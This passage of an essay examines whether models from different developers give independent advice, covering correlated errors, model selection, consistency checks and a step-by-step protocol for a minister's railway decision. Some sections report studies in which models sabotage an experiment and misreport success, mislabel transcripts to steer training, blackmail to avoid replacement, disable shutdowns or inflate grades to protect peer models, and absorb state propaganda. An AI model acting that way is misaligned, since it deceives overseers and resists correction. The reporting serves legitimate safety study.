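Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of yes/no questions, and their errors are independent. The first model also misleads the user on another 2% of questions, all of which it could have answered correctly. The second model contradicts nine in ten of the misleading answers if they are spread at random, but none if they all fall on questions that it gets wrong.

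The error correlation is 0 when the misleading answers are random and 0.18 when they are targeted. The targeted figure is less than half the 0.39 Kohli measured between ordinary models on one test, so the targeted pair would look unusually independent. If the first model misled the user on one question in a thousand, the correlation would be about 0.01, which is too small to detect with a 1,000-question exam.

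An average also gives every question the same weight. A president might ask a hundred routine questions and one about going to war, and an adviser that misled only on the question about war would have an excellent record. The worst case is therefore more informative than the average. Here, both models could be wrong together on up to 10% of questions, ten times the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

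The first model could reach that limit only if it could predict exactly where the second is wrong. If its predictions were less accurate, and the second model contradicted 30% of its misleading answers, then a set of ten such answers would contain at least one contradicted answer 97% of the time. But the two models would disagree on 18% of questions through unintentional mistakes alone, so the user would have little reason to take any one contradiction as a sign of deception.

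### When only one model has a hidden aim

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for harmful conduct by models from six developers in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, but its managers have overruled it. In another, a company founder asks the model to tidy up files in a way that would hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times per model. These are some of the results:

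| Model | Runs in which it secretly interfered with the experiment | Runs in which it altered records to hide the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 1 |

In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the experiment so that it had no effect, reported success, and admitted the change only when a manager asked direct questions. Many other models also interfered without permission, but told the team. Altering the records was different because the model was helping the user deceive others rather than pursuing its own aim.

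Secret interference came almost entirely from one model, Gemini, and a second developer's model should help most in such a case. But the second model would need access to the experiment itself. If it read only Gemini's report, it would find a plausible account of a successful run and nothing to contradict it. A minister who asks one chatbot to check another's summary has the same problem if the second chatbot never sees the original documents.

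The counts do not reliably rank the models. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario partly by testing variations of it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they may not have found the situations in which other models would do the same. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in a test.

More direct evidence for using a second developer's model comes from the same team's tests of models as judges. The judges read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help run a system for monitoring citizens. They had to label whether Claude had complied, and the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers told the judges that the developer would use any "non-compliant" label to train future models not to refuse in this way.

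Five Claude judges gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with 1% to 14% for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, so that the correct label would protect such refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's rate of wrong labels fell from 74% to 3%. The transcripts were the same, so misreading them can't explain the difference. In some cases, a judge acknowledged the refusal in its written reasoning, then argued for the wrong label because of how that label would affect training.

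Someone who used one Claude model to check another would often have received a false report, while a judge from any of the other four developers would usually have exposed it. However, the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, and looked less hard for values that might sway a GPT or Gemini judge. The result supports checking a model with one from another developer, but doesn't show that the other developers' models are generally more honest.

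### When several developers' models have the same aim

The best-known evidence that models from rival companies can behave harmfully in the same way comes from tests that Anthropic published in June 2025. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company put 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers into simulated workplaces. In one scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's emails learned that it was about to be replaced and that the person responsible was having an affair.

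Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* gives a range of 65% to 96% for leading models. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the consistency pointed to a general risk rather than a problem specific to one company's methods.

The blackmail result matters here, even though blackmail differs from misleading advice, because these models behaved alike without any contact between them. Suppose a minister asks two models whether the government should be able to shut down AI systems in an emergency. If both models tend to protect themselves, both might exaggerate the drawbacks, and their agreement would reassure the minister. Each could still be a useful check on the other on questions unrelated to that tendency, such as whether to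 close a railway.

Critics object that the scenarios were contrived, and Anthropic largely agrees. Its researchers deliberately limited the models' options and forced them to choose between failure and harm. *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* reports that when the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

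Later work strengthens the objection. In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues gave models opportunities to pursue aims such as self-preservation in four realistic settings. With ordinary instructions, the scheming rate was close to zero except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which reached 3% in one setting. Instructions designed to make models more independent and goal-driven could produce high rates, but instructions taken from real products rarely did. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini models did not scheme unprompted during coding tasks in Google's research code, though they sometimes did when the researchers encouraged independence or gave them a hidden goal.

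The 96% figure shows that models from several developers had a similar capacity for harmful conduct under the same unusual pressure, but it is little evidence of how often a chatbot would deceive a minister in an ordinary conversation. Low average rates are only partly reassuring, since a leader's most important questions may be the unusual ones.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* offers a reason for the similarity. The company considered two explanations for the blackmail. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the model might have learned it in pretraining and post-training did too little to remove it. Anthropic's experiments pointed mainly to pretraining. Other companies' models learn from much of the same public text, so if their behaviour also comes mainly from pretraining, it is likely to be similar.

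But a shared tendency doesn't have to last. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. In one experiment, training on examples of good conduct cut harmful conduct from 22% to 15%, and to 3% when the examples also explained the reasons for it. When one developer fixes a fault that its rivals' models still have, its model becomes better at checking theirs.

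A model's perfect score may partly reflect its ability to recognise a test. Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals of being in a test. Its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

### Models that protect other models

If a model is reluctant to report another model's failures, it will be a poor check on that model's advice. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Yujin Potter and colleagues asked eight models from six developers to do office tasks at a fictional company, such as grading another AI agent's work or clearing out a server. Doing the task properly would lead to the other agent's shutdown or deletion. Nobody told the models to prevent this, but all eight sometimes did, for example by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown or copying the other model's files to safety.

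*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the other agent. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's files in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly instead, and called the shutdown unethical. An open refusal is much less dangerous than a false grade for a person relying on these models, because that person can see that something is wrong.

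Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the instructions did not stress the importance of completing the task, which critics had faulted earlier tests for doing. But the instructions were not entirely neutral. The standard version, printed in the supplement to a follow-up study, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, tells the model to develop a plan, keep working and not wait for permission. The supplement describes this wording as encouraging agency.

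The supplement also shows that in the standard version both agents had names from the same model family, such as "Gemini Agent 1" and "Gemini Agent 2". The rates therefore measure how a model treats another from its own family, and might differ for another developer's model.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed that models protect other agents and do so more when they have worked well together. The exact rates replicated less closely, and those for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. When the replication replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job, the four models tested protected the human about as much. This suggests a general reluctance to harm a colleague rather than loyalty to other AI systems.

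This situation could arise when a government department has one model grade another's work and tells the grader that a poor grade will end the other model's use. A minister who asks two chatbots the same question doesn't create it, because neither chatbot has another agent to protect.

### What separate companies make less likely

Even so, the risk of deliberate deception gives a user a strong reason to consult models from more than one developer. A rogue employee, a secret order from an owner or an accident in one training run would normally affect only one company's models. A developer might also gain from a model that favours its own products, but its competitors would gain from exposing that. Some developers already test each other's models, although the results need careful reading. Anthropic, for example, helped run the tests that found secret interference mainly in a model from Google,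 a competitor, though the same tests also exposed the bias of Claude judges.

How much protection a second developer's model gives depends on how likely a shared cause is. Suppose each model has a 2% chance of acquiring a particular hidden aim, entirely through its own developer. The chance that two developers' models both have it is 0.04%. Now suppose half of that risk comes from something that would affect every developer, such as the text they all train on. The chance that both models have the aim is then about 1%, and adding more developers' models barely lowers the chance that all of them have it. Distillation and, to a lesser extent, subliminal learning could also carry an aim from one developer's model to another's.

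Companies in one country may share an interest in satisfying its government. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models from eight developers to write social media posts promoting various claims. Most of the Chinese models were 55 to 78 percentage points less likely to write posts promoting well-founded claims critical of China than posts promoting similar harmless claims. The only exception was GLM 5.2, from Z.ai. A user who consulted two of the other Chinese models might find that both avoided the same criticism, which a model from another country could supply.

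The main part of the study used claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources, excluding any that a fact-check had found to be true. Anthropic's models flagged the claim as false or questionable in 50% to 81% of cases, compared with 3% to 4% for Mistral's small Ministral models. The models had no web access and were asked to write posts rather than give advice. But the gap suggests that some developers' models are far more likely than others to warn a user about a false claim.

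### When an outsider plants the falsehood

Someone who wants to mislead a leader may not need to control any model. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites based in Moscow, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, argues that the network's purpose is to influence chatbots rather than human readers. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

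NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025) ran a broader test that August and found that chatbots repeated false claims in the news on an average of 35% of prompts. The Decoder lists individual rates from 10% for Claude to 57% for the chatbot from Inflection, an American company. The two services that Kristersson uses, ChatGPT and Mistral, had rates of 40% and 37%. From these rates alone, both could have repeated the same falsehood on anywhere from 0% to 37% of the prompts, while any pair that included Claude could have done so on at most 10%.

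Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs grooming or data voids* that NewsGuard exaggerated the problem. They objected that NewsGuard did not publish all the prompts from its Pravda audit, used obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and counted against the chatbots some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. They put 13 prompts based on Russian disinformation to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, repeatedly and from two countries. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda website.

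Nearly all of those citations came from Copilot, and nearly all were in answers to narrow questions that matched particular Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects with little reliable material for a chatbot to find. Their test was small and took place on a single day, but it shows that chatbots can use different sources, so someone who got a Pravda link from Copilot could probably have found a better source by asking another chatbot.

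But models from different developers are also most likely to fail together in data voids. Suppose three chatbots each fail to correct about a quarter of false stories. If their failures were independent, all three would fail on 1.6% of stories. Suppose instead that a tenth of the stories have no reliable coverage, and each chatbot independently fails on 90% of these but only 18% of the rest. Each still fails on about a quarter overall, but all three fail on 7.8%. If a propagandist spread only stories without reliable coverage, all three would fail on 73% of them.

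Chatbots did better in a more recent test. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots with web access in July 2026. The questions covered 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran, and half the questions assumed the falsehood was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many "failed" answers still gave useful context. The new test used different questions, so it doesn't show how much chatbots have improved.

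A planted source can mislead a chatbot. Meta AI told the researchers that a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France came from the French magazine Le Point, but the magazine had published no such story. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video that impersonated it. If several chatbots had named the same respectable magazine, a user would have had even less reason to doubt them, but could have exposed the fake by checking the magazine itself. Published corrections don't always solve the problem. Full Fact found that several models repeated false claims even after the charity had written about them.

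Governments can also influence models through pretraining text. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in one public training collection, or 1.64%, matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. When the researchers gave a Llama model extra training on as few as 6,400 such documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

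This experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers, though it doesn't show that China wrote the articles for that purpose. The effect may be larger in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. An official who asked several models about Xinjiang in Uyghur could get the same slant from all of them, even if every developer wanted its model to be neutral.

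Developers can remove propaganda from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers blocked known disinformation sites and filtered Russian-language text on subjects where the state suppresses opposing views. They knew of no earlier model trained this way. Such a model could expose propaganda that other models had absorbed, as long as its developers had recognised the source and the model did not retrieve the same claims through a web search.

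## How can a decision-maker obtain more independent advice?

A decision-maker can try to make advice more independent by changing the models, the questions, the documents or the people. Changing the models takes the least effort.

### Choosing a different developer

Gorbett and colleagues measured how much it helps to pair models from different families. Fifteen open models from five families, including Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, judged whether claims from five datasets were true or false. Some claims were simple, such as that one number is larger than another, while others required reading a passage or a film review.

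The researchers did not chat with the models. They read each model's internal values with a probe, a simple formula that they had fitted to claims labelled true or false. They tried two kinds of probe. False agreement is the share of false claims that both models' probes accepted:

| | Two models from one family | Two models from different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
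| False agreement, first probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, second probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Errors were less closely correlated between families than within them, but false agreement in mixed-family pairs was less than a percentage point lower with one probe and half a point higher with the other. The increase arose because two of the five families contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, false agreement on the second probe was 8.4% for both mixed and same-family pairs.

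A lower correlation helped so little because it reduces only one of the two terms in the formula for joint errors. The other term, the product of the two error rates, accounted for about half of the false agreement.

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. For 9.8% of false claims, both models are wrong. If replacing one of them with a model from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26, that rate falls to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 17.3% would achieve about the same reduction. But if the replacement model accepts 26% of false claims instead of 20%, the rate is 9.8% again, even with the lower correlation.

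False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, but differed much less between the two kinds of pair. A user therefore can't tell from the developers' names whether two models will check each other well.

These results come from probes run with the models' written reasoning switched off, so chatbots' replies might overlap more or less. But Kohli's study of commercial models also found that errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different developers than between models from the same developer. A second developer's model is still worth consulting, because it costs little and protects against a fault or hidden aim that only one company's models have. The user should also make sure that the second model is accurate, to reduce ordinary mistakes.

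### Choosing models by how they err

When models' errors are correlated, adding an accurate model to a panel can help little because it repeats the others' answers. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) therefore proposes starting with the most accurate model and repeatedly adding the one that provides the most new information about the right answer. The paper also proves that if errors are independent, the best panel consists of the most accurate models.

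Information can be measured in bits. A decision-maker who considers yes and no equally likely has one bit of uncertainty. An adviser who is right 80% of the time removes 0.28 bits of it. A second adviser of the same accuracy removes another 0.18 bits if the two make independent errors, but only 0.06 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

On medical exam questions, the method chose two OpenAI models and one each from the developers of Qwen, Kimi and Gemini. Together, these five were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models, most of which came from OpenAI. The best model alone was wrong 16.9% of the time in one run, so adding the other four lowered the error rate by only about half a percentage point. Another method, which put more weight on avoiding similar models, added several weak ones and had an error rate of around 17.3%.

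A person who already relies on one model needs to know which second model would best expose the first one's mistakes. Kotte (2026), in *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong*, studied this with programs that label words in a text, for example as names or places. Kotte used the second program to help decide which of the first program's labels a person should check, but not to change the labels.

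Choosing the partner that was most often right where the first program was wrong achieved 82% of the best possible improvement. Choosing the most accurate partner achieved about 70%, no better than choosing one at random. The first method also beat both alternatives on a new dataset that Kotte selected after finalizing it. A program that helped another was not necessarily helped as much in return. On one dataset, adding a Gemma program to XLM-R brought four times the improvement that adding XLM-R to Gemma did.

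Advising a minister is very different from labelling words, but the same reasoning should apply, since a second adviser is most useful where the first is wrong. Those cases are hard to find. Kotte needed about 100 known errors by the first program, and a model that is wrong 10% of the time would have to answer about 1,000 questions to make that many. Turkmen and colleagues used almost 6,700 questions with known answers.

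*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) also suggests that, when combining forecasts, differences between models' errors matter more than the models' accuracy. It fitted a formula to combine forecasts from 15 models on 94 past questions. The formula tended to give more weight to models whose errors were less like the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48), and almost no extra weight to more accurate models. With so few models and questions, this pattern could be due to chance.

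Another approach needs no answer key. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compares how models write, using the kind of software that compresses files. If two models' answers share many patterns, a file containing both compresses to little more than the size of one:

**distance = (compressed size of both together − smaller compressed size) / larger compressed size**

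If two answers compress to 500 and 600 bytes separately and 800 together, the distance between them is (800 − 500)/600, or 0.5. The study then adjusted for similarities that come only from the answers' length and mix of characters. It used this measure to compare 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests. Models that wrote more differently also shared fewer wrong answers on ten exams, though the relationship was weak.

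Panels of five language models chosen because they write differently gave a wrong majority answer on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for other panels with equally accurate members. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from 0.35 to 2.17 percentage points. When all five members were wrong, the chosen panels may also have been less likely to agree on the same wrong answer, but the interval for that difference includes zero. The chosen panels came from more than 500,000 possible ones, so someone deciding among three or four chatbots has much less variety to choose from.

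### Checking for hollow agreement

Even two carefully chosen models will share some mistakes. A decision-maker can find some of these without an answer key by using Gorbett and colleagues' check, which presents a claim and its opposite to each model separately.

A model that accepts the false claim in a pair either contradicts itself, by accepting the true one too, or flips the pair, by rejecting the true one. Two models can therefore share an error in four ways:

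**false agreement = both contradict themselves + only the first does, while the second flips + only the second does, while the first flips + both flip**

Someone who doesn't know which claims are true can be certain only of the first kind, which made up 6 of the 10 shared errors in the earlier example of 100 pairs.

The check also sets an upper limit on false agreements, because two models can falsely agree only if they accept the same claim. Suppose the models in the example accept the same claim on 80 of the 100 pairs. A user who doesn't know which claims are true can conclude that between 6 and 80 of those agreements (at least 7.5%) include a false claim. The true figure is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow this range from the models' answers alone, without further assumptions.

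The check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, in tests on models' own yes/no answers, adjusted for a tendency to answer yes too often. It works worst on models that rarely contradict themselves, which are also the models people are most likely to trust.

A minister could use the check on the main facts behind a decision. An aide tells each model in one conversation that replacement buses would cost less than a railway line's subsidy, and in a separate conversation that they would not. If both models accept both statements, their agreement is not evidence about the cost, because they may be agreeing with whatever the aide says. The two statements must contradict each other. "The buses would be cheaper" and "the buses would be slower" can both be true, so accepting both would not show that a model agrees with whatever it is told.

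### Asking neutrally and separately

The easiest change is to ask for advice without stating one's own opinion. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American physicians worked on difficult cases with a version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's view first, while the other wrote down its own diagnoses and pasted them in with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's.

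Telling the model to ignore the physician's diagnoses did not work well. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports the published trial's analysis of 58 cases. The model repeated every diagnosis on the physician's list in 48% of cases when it answered after the physician, but in only 3% when it answered first. A minister who wants a model's own view should therefore withhold theirs until the model has answered, instead of asking the model to ignore it.

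If the text already leans toward one answer, it may help to ask the model what it would say if the text leaned the other way. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how much six models' agreement with a claim changed when the wording suggested the claim was true or false. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced the effect moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking them to consider how they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite reduced it to almost zero, and the models still responded to real evidence.

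A decision-maker can also reword the question instead of paying for more models. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) compared asking several models the same yes/no question with asking one model several versions of it, taking a vote on the answers in each case. The single-model vote often did better. Rewording probably helps most when a question is ambiguous, and it can't correct an error that the model makes under every wording.

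Each model should answer before seeing the other's reply, because models in debates often abandoned right answers after reading wrong ones. An aide should save both original replies before showing either to the other model.

### Giving models different evidence

Models that read the same briefing can all repeat its mistakes, so giving each a different set of documents should make their errors less alike. This argument comes from probability, and no published experiment seems to have tested it by comparing panels of models given shared documents with panels given separate ones.

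The earlier pair of advisers are each wrong 20% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.5. If giving them separate documents made their errors independent without making either less accurate, the answers they agree on would be right 94.1% of the time instead of 85.7%. But each adviser would have less information, and if that raised their error rates to 29%, the whole gain would disappear. They would also then agree on only 59% of questions instead of 84%, leaving the minister with many more conflicts to resolve.

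Giving each model different documents makes sense when each set is sufficient to answer the question. For example, a ministry's accounts and a regional council's submission might each be enough to assess a railway line. If one model received only the costs and another only the passenger numbers, neither would have enough information to assess it.

### Asking for the case against

A decision-maker can also ask for the best argument against the option they favour. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested a language model as a devil's advocate in group decisions. One junior member said the model made them feel less alone in disagreeing. But participants described its effect on decisions as subtle, and one doubted it was worth the mental effort.

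An experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann suggests that the balance of arguments matters. Ordinary chatbots brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, but chatbots instructed to be more sycophantic had a weaker effect. The researchers did not test a chatbot that argued against the user, so the benefit of asking for opposing arguments is only an inference.

A model asked for objections will produce some, even to an excellent plan. A minister choosing between two options learns more by asking for the case against each in separate conversations, then checking whether either answer contains an important fact that the briefing left out.

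### Testing models on past decisions

Amoei and colleagues propose measuring shared errors in hospitals before anyone relies on a model. A clinician and a model each diagnose the same past cases without seeing the other's answer. Reviewers then count how often both are right, only one is wrong, or both are wrong.

In their worked example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong on 8%, only the model on 6%, and both on 1.5%, so the clinician's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, so joint failures are about twice as common as independence would predict. Their suggested rule is to reject a model if joint failures exceed 1.2 times the expected rate. But even a pair with independent errors would pass this test with enough certainty in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000.

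No minister has 20,000 past decisions to test models on, but a much smaller test can detect a strong dependence between two models' errors. Suppose two models that are each wrong 20% of the time answer 30 yes/no questions from old decisions. If their errors were independent, they would get three or more of the same questions wrong 12% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.5, that would happen 72% of the time. Three or more shared errors would therefore be a reason to look for a different second model, though not proof that the errors are correlated.

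The old decisions must be ones whose outcomes the models couldn't have read about, such as internal forecasts the ministry never published. A bad outcome doesn't prove the advice was bad, so predictions of specific results are easier to score than recommendations. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published an audit like theirs, and there is no comparable experiment with political leaders.

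### Adding people with their own sources

The best evidence for mixing people and models comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five models from different developers. Each model left the correct diagnosis out of its top five in 34% to 54% of cases. A single physician listed it in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model had missed, and a group of five physicians in 55% to 65%.

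Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, yet adding one physician improved every model's results. Two models gave the same wrong diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did. The physicians' errors differed from the models' even though they read the same case descriptions and had no separate evidence. These models are now old, and physicians may catch fewer errors in newer ones.

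An adviser whose errors are independent of the models' can add more than another similar model, even if that adviser is less accurate. For example, if two models are each right 80% of the time and share evidence that misleads on 13.6% of questions, they are right 85.7% of the time when they agree. If a third such model also agrees, that rises only to 86.3%. If the third adviser is instead an official who is right 70% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the models', agreement raises it to 93.3%. An official who has read only the same briefing as the models wouldn't meet that condition.

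The official also needs to form a view before reading the models' answers. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which incorrect advice from a model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though they had received 20 hours of training in using AI.

The trial by Everett and colleagues provides some evidence against judging first. Physicians scored 85% overall when they saw the model's view first and 82% when they judged first, a difference that could be due to chance. But those who saw the model's view first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model alone did at least as well as either group, so following it usually helped. Judging first makes more sense when the purpose is to catch the model's mistakes, because an official who adopts its answer can no longer catch them.

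### A protocol for one decision

Suppose a minister is inclined to close a rural railway line. Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

1. Before anyone opens a chatbot, the minister privately writes down a preference and what would change it. An official from the region, who has not read the ministry's briefing, talks to passengers and bus companies and writes a separate recommendation.

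2. An aide who doesn't know the minister's preference writes the question: "A rural railway line carries 900 passengers a day and needs a subsidy of €6 million a year. What are the options, which would you choose, and what fact would change your answer?" The minister still has to decide how much public money such a service deserves.

3. The aide puts the question to two accurate models from different developers, in new conversations with stored memories switched off. One model gets the ministry's accounts and the other gets the regional council's submission, which has its own cost estimates. If the recommendations differ, the aide starts again with the documents swapped. A recommendation that moves with the documents points to conflicting evidence, while one that stays with the model points to a difference in judgement.

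4. The aide picks the few facts on which the decision depends, such as whether buses would cost less than the subsidy, and puts each fact and its opposite to both models in separate conversations. If either model contradicts itself, an analyst checks the fact. The analyst also traces the most important fact to its original source, even if the models agree on it, because the check can't detect a shared flip.

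5. The aide asks each model for the strongest case against closing the line and, in another conversation, against keeping it open. The minister looks for checkable facts that nobody had raised before.

6. The minister now compares the official's recommendation with the models' answers. If they conflict, a second official who has seen neither reviews the evidence, as Amoei and colleagues recommend when a clinician and a model disagree.

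7. The officials and the models each estimate the chance of a result that the ministry can measure, such as at least 600 people a day using the replacement buses a year after closure. The aide saves the estimates and scores them later if the line closes. Over time, such records would give the ministry its own test of which advisers fail together, though it would need to start a new one whenever a developer replaces its model.

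The work with the models might take an afternoon, and the official's visit might take a week. If the minister has only an hour, asking one good model a neutral question and phoning someone who knows the line would probably be more useful than asking five chatbots the same leading question.
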